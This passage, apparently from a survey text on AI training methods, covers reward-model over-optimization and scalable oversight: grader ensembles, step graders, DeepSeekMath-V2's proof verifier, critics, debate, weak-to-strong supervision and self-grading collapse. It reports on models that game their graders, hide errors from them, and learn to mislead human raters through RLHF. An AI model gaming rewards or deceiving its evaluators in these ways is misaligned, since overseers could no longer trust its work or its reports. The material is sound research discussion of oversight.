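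For reinforcement learning, the true score is highest where log d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls back to 0 at d = 7.4. The constants differ between the two methods, so these numbers can't be compared with those in the table. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes during training don't affect quality, so KL divergence alone doesn't show how badly a model has over-optimized.

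The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

### Why the score eventually falls

Random errors in the grader can't explain the decline. Suppose the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, and the other point is noise. But a higher score still means a better response on average, so choosing the highest-scoring response doesn't lower quality on average.

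True quality falls only if the grader is more wrong about unusual responses than about ordinary ones. Suppose longer answers were usually better in the comparisons the grader learned from. The grader may have learned to reward length without learning when an answer is too long. This does little harm while answers are a normal length, but training will keep lengthening them until the extra length makes them worse. Gao and colleagues consider errors of this kind the main reason for the decline, and say they have seen models write very long answers when people wanted short ones.

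Larger graders had a smaller b, meaning their mistakes did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, though graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Four times as many comparisons improved a grader substantially, but showing it the same comparisons four times made no difference.

A larger language model did not over-optimize more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, although the comparison involved only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

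The gold grader is a convenient but imperfect substitute for people. It had the same basic design as the small graders, so they may have shared some of its mistakes. The experiment also leaves out cases where people's own judgments are wrong.

### How much more comparisons help

Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across model sizes and training methods, including methods that train a model directly on preferences without a separate grader. It also notes that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is finished.

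Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

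where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. If K is small, the limit comes from staying so close to the starting model. If K is large, the limit comes from how little the comparisons reveal, and moving further brings no benefit even with the best possible grader.

The gain grows slowly because finding better responses takes ever larger samples. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. If the gain grows with the square root of log M, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

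To test the formula, the researchers used a gold grader with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller graders on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For a grader with 0.6 billion parameters, a line based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding of diminishing returns. For the two larger graders, √(log M) did better than log M in the tests. The pattern also held when noise had changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly worse.

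According to this account, the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not reinforcement learning, and their labels did not come from people. Their formula also assumes that someone chose the pairs to compare before knowing anything about which responses were good. Choosing new pairs as the model improves might work better.

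### Staying close and using several graders

The most common defense is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used one to keep the model from producing summaries too different from those their grader had learned from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, and the penalty only made the model settle at a shorter distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

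A penalty can still matter in practice, because a developer without the gold score doesn't know when to stop. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares training with a KL penalty to training that instead rewards varied responses. The KL penalty kept training stable even at a higher learning rate. Without it, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimized severely. Smaller and larger models moved about as far from the starting model without immediately collapsing, so no single distance is safe for every model.

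Another defense is to train several graders and combine their scores. A cautious developer might use the lowest score. Suppose three graders give a padded answer 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3. The model then receives only 0.3, so it gains little from padding. But if all three graders learned to score longer answers higher, they might give 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and even the lowest score would encourage padding.

Graders that learn from the same comparisons are likely to share mistakes, just as demonstrators who read the same textbook do. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which combining graders reduced over-optimization. One of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

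Disagreement between graders can also show where people's judgments would be most useful. Christiano and colleagues trained three graders and asked people about the clips on which the graders disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### Collecting fresh judgments

A developer can keep asking people about the model's latest responses instead of limiting how far the model moves. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this continued feedback. When the grader for the video game Pong learned only from comparisons made early in training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The grader had apparently learned from those comparisons to penalize missing the ball, but not to reward scoring.

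The formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of how much fresh judgments might help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new grader before each one. If every round follows the same formula, the total is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)) = d × (a − b × log d) + b × d × log k

so the additional gain is b × d × log k. In the earlier example, where a was 1 and b was 0.5, the true score had fallen back to 0 at d = 7.4. Two rounds over the same distance would give 2.6, nearly twice the highest score possible with a single grader.

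Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. It can't hold indefinitely as rounds are added, since the predicted gain would grow without limit. New graders also don't reduce random noise, which wastes part of the effort in every round.

Fresh judgments have a clear advantage over the other two defenses because they give the grader data on the responses it has begun to misjudge. A KL penalty only keeps the model away from such responses, including any that are really better. But fresh judgments are expensive, especially when an expert needs an hour to judge a single response.

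### Graders that reason before scoring

A conventional grader reads a response and produces a number, but a language model can write out its reasons before giving a score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes a grader that explains its verdict on each step of a solution. Trained on as few as 8,000 labeled steps, it was more accurate than conventional graders trained on far more labels.

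This reduces the number of labels needed, and people can check the written reasons. But the result measures accuracy on a fixed set of solutions, so it is little evidence of what happens once a model trains against the grader. A persuasive but wrong argument might mislead a reasoning grader as easily as it misleads a person.

### Scoring the steps

A grader can also judge each step of a solution. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared this with judging only the final answer. Getting answers right took less labeling when only final answers were scored, but getting the reasoning right as well required scores for the steps or an approximation of them. The researchers recommend scoring outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and scoring steps elsewhere.

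*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, explains how to train such a grader. People mark the steps of a solution as correct until they reach the first mistake. The grader learns to predict the probability that each step is correct, and its score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. One doubtful step can therefore give the whole solution a low score. If nine steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the solution scores 0.18. Longer solutions also score lower when the probability per step is the same. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55.

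*TextualVerifier* (2025) cites the main result from Lightman and colleagues, who reached 78.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems by having a grader choose among many solutions (best-of-n). Graders of final answers scored well below that. Because no model was trained against the grader in this test, the result doesn't show how reliable the grader would remain over thousands of training steps.

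Zhang and colleagues trained small models on generated story problems and found that using step scores in training reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate. Each problem came with a complete record of its quantities and how they depended on one another, and a program, rather than a learned grader, scored the model's steps by comparing them with that record. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct step scores help, but it didn't test whether a learned grader can supply them.

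Learned step graders have the same weaknesses as other learned graders. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit their regular mistakes without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes checking steps with fixed programs wherever possible. This is easier in formal reasoning, where logic decides whether a step is correct, and *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research on step grading has concentrated there. When a model searches for information, a grader also has to judge whether the documents the model found support each step.

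### A grader for written proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are a demanding test for a learned grader, because an answer key can't check them and a single hidden error makes a proof worthless. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines several of these defenses: a grader that reasons, a second grader that checks the first one's criticisms, and regular updates with new proofs. (This is not the Shao whose team trained Qwen on random scores.)

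The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from mathematics competitions, and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader, itself a language model, then learned by reinforcement learning to write a list of problems with each proof and give a score. Its reward was

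1 − |its score − the mathematicians' score|

as long as it followed the required format. If the mathematicians gave 0.5 and the grader gave 1, it earned 0.5.

A grader could earn this reward in full by correctly giving a flawed proof 0, even if the error it described wasn't there. To prevent this, mathematicians also rated the grader's written criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second grader to predict those ratings by checking whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero.

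The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores for proofs were as accurate as before. But the second grader gave those ratings, and the first grader had trained against it, so some of the improvement could be over-optimization. Ratings from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

### Training the prover to find its own mistakes

The researchers then trained a prover against this grader. When they asked a model to prove a theorem and assess its own proof, it tended to claim success even when the grader easily found errors. They therefore made the prover write an assessment after each proof and rewarded it with

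0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is a measure of how closely the prover's score for its own proof matches the grader's, multiplied by the second grader's rating of the written assessment. The table assumes that this rating is always 1.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
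| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover whose proof fails gets some reward if it admits the failure and none if it claims success. A correct proof earns much more, so the prover does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. These rewards all depend on the grader's score, so if the grader misses an error and gives the proof a 1, a prover that also overlooks or conceals the error gets the full reward.

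### Updating the grader as the prover improves

A better prover makes subtler mistakes, so the grader needs new examples. Mathematicians could label them, but labeling takes longer as the proofs get harder. Shao and colleagues first had the grader list possible errors for the mathematicians to review, and then automated that review too.

For each new proof, the grader writes many independent analyses. When an analysis reports an error, the second grader checks it several times, and the error counts if most of the checks support it. If enough supported analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported error is supported, the proof gets a label of 1. The remaining cases go to a mathematician or are dropped. The grader then trains on these labels.

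Repeating the analysis can catch errors that a single reading would usually miss. If the grader notices a subtle error 10% of the time, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Training on the resulting labels teaches the grader to notice such errors in one reading. The second grader limits false alarms by checking each reported error, which takes less skill than finding one.

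In the last two rounds, automatic labeling replaced the mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

The contest results are more informative because mathematicians judged the final proofs. The system used a lot of computation on each problem. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

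| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

On the 2024 Putnam, the system scored 118 of 120 points, and the best human contestant scored 90. This meets the stricter standard of outscoring the best person on the same test, but the contestants had far less time to check their work. The problems had also been public for many months when DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included solutions to some of them.

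The mathematicians' agreement with the grader is evidence that it stayed reliable. The 20 fully solved problems all had proofs that passed 64 analyses, and where the system failed, it could usually identify the real gap in its proof. If the prover had learned to hide errors from the grader on a large scale, some of these proofs would probably have been wrong. Twenty problems are too few to rule out occasional hidden errors, and competition problems are easier to judge than research. Shao and colleagues' other tests are weaker evidence, because several used the system's own grader to score the proofs.

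### What keeps the grader tied to correctness

If the grader never detects a certain fallacy, analyzing a proof repeatedly won't reveal it. The automatic procedure then labels the proof as correct, the next grader learns to approve the fallacy, and the prover earns points for using it. The grader and the prover could both become more confident while the proofs got worse, and their scores for each other wouldn't show the decline.

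Correcting such a blind spot requires information from outside the loop. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, mathematicians provided it by scoring the first proofs, rating the first criticisms and checking some of the later labels. The model had also learned a great deal of mathematics from human writing. This information is especially useful in mathematics because the same rules of logic apply to every new proof, so a grader that knows them can find new errors by working longer. Working longer on a question of taste doesn't reveal what other people would prefer.

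Proof checkers are another source of outside information. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean as the basis for training a grader of ordinary written proofs. The grader labels each step as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole proof. For a proof with an error, its score for the steps is

share of correct steps it labels correct × share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect

If one step in ten is wrong, a grader that approves every step is right about 90% of them but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that rejects every step also scores 0 × 1 = 0. This step score makes up 70% of the reward and the verdict score 30%, and the grader earns nothing if its verdict contradicts its labels. It therefore can't do well by approving or rejecting everything, as it might if it were rewarded for accuracy alone. Lean can't prevent every mistake, however, because a person or program still has to match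 the written steps to formal ones.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes training step graders without known answers, by using more computation to check. As in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, the extra checking can make a grader more consistent and help it catch errors that it would otherwise catch only sometimes, but its verdicts can agree and still be wrong.

Answer keys could make it easy to test even proof graders. If a problem has a known answer, any proof of a different answer must contain an error, so a grader that approves one has made a mistake. Developers could mix such problems into training and track how often this happens. But occasional tests might not be enough to correct a grader, since Egashira and colleagues had to use a correct checker in every second training step to prevent a collapse.

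## Can a grader judge work it could not have produced?

People graded DeepSeekMath-V2's answers to the 2024 Putnam, even though the system outscored every human contestant. They could do so because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, bases a general argument on this difference. A model that learns from demonstrations rarely gets far beyond people, because the demonstrators have to know how to do the task well. Scoring only requires a person to recognize a good result, so training on scores would let a model improve beyond what people can do, up to the limit of what they can recognize.

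The argument needs three premises: judging is easier than producing, training cannot exploit the judge's mistakes, and the quality of the work can be judged from the work itself. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets similar requirements for graders and argues that only formal graders, such as proof checkers, running code and game rules, meet them today. It predicts that human graders, reward models and language-model judges will become exploitable if a model is trained against them for long enough.

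The same paper claims that a model can't climb above its judge's ability to tell good work from bad. Its own simulation shows that this limit is looser than it sounds. If a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, and the judge's errors are random, then picking the highest-scoring of N attempts gives

gain in true quality = ρ × (gain with a perfect judge)

Given 4,096 attempts, a perfect grader picks one about 3.6 standard deviations better than average. A grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picks one about 1.8 standard deviations better. A mediocre grader can therefore pick out exceptional work, as long as its mistakes are random.

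### When is judging easier?

Anyone who can check answers can in principle produce them, by trying candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) concludes that the difference between checking and producing is the amount of searching required. Testing one code on a four-digit lock takes a second, but finding the right code can take 10,000 tries.

Judging loses this advantage when there is little to search. Leike and colleagues give the example of yes-or-no questions, where a judge who sees only the answer "yes" has to work out the answer herself. Asking for an explanation as well usually restores the advantage. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, adds harder cases. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is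 healthy would take years.

In a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike treats such cases as exceptions and offers academic review as evidence. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewers can also agree because they share mistaken tastes. Everyday examples of easy judging are a biased sample too, since people mostly delegate work they can check.

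*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well language models judge and write solutions to open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. People marked each step of three models' solutions, and each model then marked its own. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model could match the share it had written correctly by approving every step.

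### A Sudoku, a proof and a policy plan

A finished Sudoku satisfies all three premises. The judge checks that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and that the original clues are unchanged. A child can do this for a puzzle she could not solve. If she is careful, she makes no mistakes for training to exploit, and nothing outside the grid affects whether the solution is right.

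A forty-page proof in ordinary language still contains everything the judge needs, but one false step can invalidate it. Suppose a reader overlooks one kind of gap 30% of the time and every other kind 5% of the time. Training on her verdicts will favor wrong proofs with the kind of gap she overlooks most often. A reader may also sense that a proof is wrong without being able to say where. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) treats recognizing a flaw and explaining it as separate abilities, and suggests that some difference between them is likely to remain even for proofs.

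A grader can't tell from reading a ten-year plan to make a city's housing cheaper whether it will work. The grader can check that the budget adds up, that the cited studies exist and that no step relies on money already spent. But the outcome also depends on interest rates, migration and how builders and voters respond, so two equally convincing plans could have opposite results. Unless the developer waits for those results before scoring the plan, training can only reward what convinces the grader now.

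A short story falls between the proof and the plan in how easily a grader can judge it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests that the advantage of judging over producing is especially large in creative work, because a writer has to achieve both quality and novelty. A reader's enjoyment is good evidence of quality, but a reader can't judge novelty without knowing what other people have written. The paper also acknowledges that such judgments are approximate, so using them to select work raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good result.

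### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human raters make mistakes that training can exploit. (This is a different Wen from the one whose team proposed CoT-Pass@K.) RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training against a learned grader.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on scores from graders meant to stand in for human raters. For programs, the grader gave a point for passing the two simplest tests, because programmers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

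People then judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. For the reading task, 35 raters hired online had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and grader used in training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
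|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader trained on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, grader trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. After the models were trained with the first grader, raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the raters had not become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Models trained on correct scores became more accurate and misled people far less often.

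Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code for this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which left too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The grader never saw the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could earn points only by sounding convincing.

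With the general grader, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the grader's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the grader the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the grader's score rose. For programming, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not repeat that training or the study with human raters.

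The original researchers replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies' training software also cuts off long texts, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it.

The critique is convincing about the size of the effect, since the figures in the table are weak evidence of how often well-designed training would mislead people. But models that learned to convince a poorly informed grader also became better at misleading human raters who had the passage and could have checked. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products trained on users' reactions.

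### Critics that point out flaws

It is hard to confirm that a long program has no bugs, but fairly easy to confirm a particular bug once someone has pointed it out. A critic is a model trained to point out flaws. According to Leike's essay, the critic in *Self-critiquing models* helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. They made the bugs hard enough that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

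CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. A person had already caught all of those natural errors, so the inserted bugs are a better test of whether a critic can find what people miss. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

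The critic also reported bugs that weren't there. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so people could reject some of its mistakes. But the benefit may not last. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved with practice until assistance no longer helped them. Gains measured on newcomers to a task may therefore overstate how much a critic would help experts.

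### Debate between models

In a debate, one model defends an answer, another can attack it, and a judge decides. Researchers hope a weak judge can follow an exchange between experts even if the judge couldn't have found the answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose solutions could all be checked exactly. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the same judge heard only the proposer's defense. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

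| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance. The Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. This matters because accepting a wrong solution does more damage in training than rejecting a correct one.

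Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of testing them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, which a developer could get without running a debate.

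Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not train any model against the judge's verdicts. They also leave open whether the result holds for work that can't be checked exactly. Earlier results were mixed. Elasky and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues (2024) found debate helped judges who couldn't see the relevant passage, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak or no gains when judges had the same information as the debaters. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and got the best results from debate, but success in all four declined as the supervised model grew stronger.

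Discussion can also make judges worse. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested a different kind of debate, in which several small language models criticize and refine one another's judgments. Accuracy fell in every arrangement they tried. Their results also cast doubt on choosing a judge for open-ended tasks by how well it does on tasks with exact answers. Phi-4 was the best of the small models at deciding whether an answer was correct, but came ninth at rating the quality of open-ended replies.

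### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with a game between "provers" and a small "verifier", which learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A helpful prover earns points for getting correct solutions accepted, and a deceptive prover for getting wrong ones accepted. In each round, the verifier trains on the latest deceptive solutions, and the helpful prover has to write clearly enough for the verifier to tell its solutions apart from them.

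On school mathematics problems, this training also made people with little time more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the deceptive prover's. Training a prover can therefore make the same raters better or worse at checking its work, depending on what the training rewards. But the game needs correct answers to train the verifier, and nobody has those for a housing plan. Elasky and colleagues add that the method optimizes how easy the reasoning is to follow, rather than whether the conclusion is true.

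### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Perhaps a strong model could learn to do a task correctly even from a grader who is often wrong. Suppose the grader labels 80% of examples correctly and makes random mistakes on the rest. The model can't predict random mistakes, so the best it can do is learn the correct rule, and it ends up more accurate than the grader. A strong model may also already know how to do the task from its earlier training, in which case the labels only have to show which task people want.

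Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found this effect by training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. When they adjusted the training to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers, it performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was better than its supervisor but below GPT-4's full ability.

The argument fails if the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. If the supervisor labels every confident but wrong argument as correct, a strong student can learn that pattern, and a stronger one may learn it more exactly. The experiment also only trained the strong model to imitate weak labels. Having it search for answers that the weak model would approve would be more likely to exploit the supervisor's mistakes.

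A supervisor can be useful without being stronger than the model it supervises. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect another's errors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, checkers of the same size from different model families did as well as much stronger ones, probably because their mistakes differed from those of the model they checked. On TriviaQA, where a model has to recall facts without answer options, stronger checkers did better, probably because a checker that reasons differently can catch a reasoning error but may still lack the fact it needs.

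### Why a model might grade itself

People often recognize a name they couldn't recall. If language models are also better at recognizing good answers than at producing them, a model could improve by training on its own judgments of its answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds that the gap between the two abilities depends on the task. One study it cites found no gap when a Qwen-2 model answered factual questions, and another describes cases in which models are better at producing answers than at judging them. The review also cites a theory that self-training makes the two abilities converge, in which case a model would lose its advantage as a judge as it trained on its own judgments.

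*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the simplest form of self-grading, which uses a majority vote. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution that reaches the most common final answer earns a point. The model then trains on these scores and repeats the process on the next problems. Early in training, the vote is usually more accurate than a single attempt, for the same reason that a vote among demonstrators can be more accurate than the average demonstrator.

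*Co-RL* (2026) works out what happens next. Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular problem correctly, and suppose for simplicity that there is only one wrong answer. Training changes p at the rate

η × p × (1 − p) × G(p)

where η is the learning rate and G(p) is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. A probability of 60% therefore rises towards 100%, and a probability of 40% falls towards zero. At exactly 50% nothing changes on average, but the slightest move in either direction then grows.

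Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 70 problems and a 20% chance of solving each of 30 others. Its average score is 48%. If each problem followed the formula separately, the model would end up always solving the 70 and never the 30, for a score of 70%. The starting model could have scored nearly as high by voting over many attempts. The trained model would also no longer solve any of the 30 problems it used to solve one time in five.

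When there are several wrong answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

### How self-grading collapses

A model doesn't learn each problem separately, so the correct votes in a batch can improve it even when others are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch push the model's parameters in the same direction. Errors that push in unrelated directions largely cancel, but errors that share a direction accumulate. The paper cites several studies in which training without correct answers collapsed, and others in which it reinforced the model's existing preferences or lost correct answers because the majority was wrong.

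*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions with majority-vote scores. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question, which earned full marks because all its attempts agreed. In one chemistry problem, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but still gave 0 as its final answer.

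A model trained with a method such as GRPO could not recover from this by training further on its own votes, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores. A developer who watched only the training score would see perfect results. To stop before the collapse, the developer needs at least a few correct answers from an outside source to detect when true accuracy has started to fall.

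*Co-RL* has several models grade one another instead. If a model's most common answer is wrong but the other models' most common answer is right, their votes can correct it, which its own votes could not. This helps only where the models make different mistakes.

When work has no final answer to count, a model has to grade its attempts by judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines this for moral arguments, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own verdicts. The researchers compared the model's choices between pairs of arguments with ratings from people. After training, it chose the argument people preferred about 82% of the time, no more often than before.

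The original judge agreed with people on 93.3% of the pairs where they strongly preferred one argument, but on only 55.0% of the pairs they rated about equally. A judge with 31 billion parameters did little better on the close pairs, at 57.1%. Human raters disagree about such pairs too, so many of them may have no clear winner. But as a model improves, its attempts are likely to become closer in quality, and more of its scores will then come from comparisons where its judge does little better than chance.

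## Does the method carry over to open-ended reasoning?

Open-ended tasks, such as advising a patient, planning a study or arguing a court case, have many acceptable answers, and no program can decide whether a given answer is good. Training on scored attempts could still make a model better at these tasks in two independent ways. Skills the model learns from mathematics and code might carry over, or developers might train it on open-ended tasks directly, scoring its answers with a less exact check.

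### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

To find out whether skills spread, researchers can train a model on mathematics alone and then test it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter starting model. They trained one copy with GRPO and an answer key, and another to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to the same kind of problems. The table gives percentage scores.

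| Test | Starting model | Imitation | Scored attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
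| Detecting invented claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained on scored attempts improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the imitation-trained copy got worse on six of them. But the two largest gains from scored attempts, in planning and conversation, came on tests where the starting model scored about 10%. A model that hasn't been trained to answer questions often loses points by ignoring the required format, so some of those gains may come from better formatting. The average gain on the other six tests was 6.8 points, compared with 26.1 in mathematics.

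The same two tests also distort the researchers' summary measure, the transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

The index for the last four tests in the table is 29.3. About 88% of that comes from the conversation test, because its score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%.

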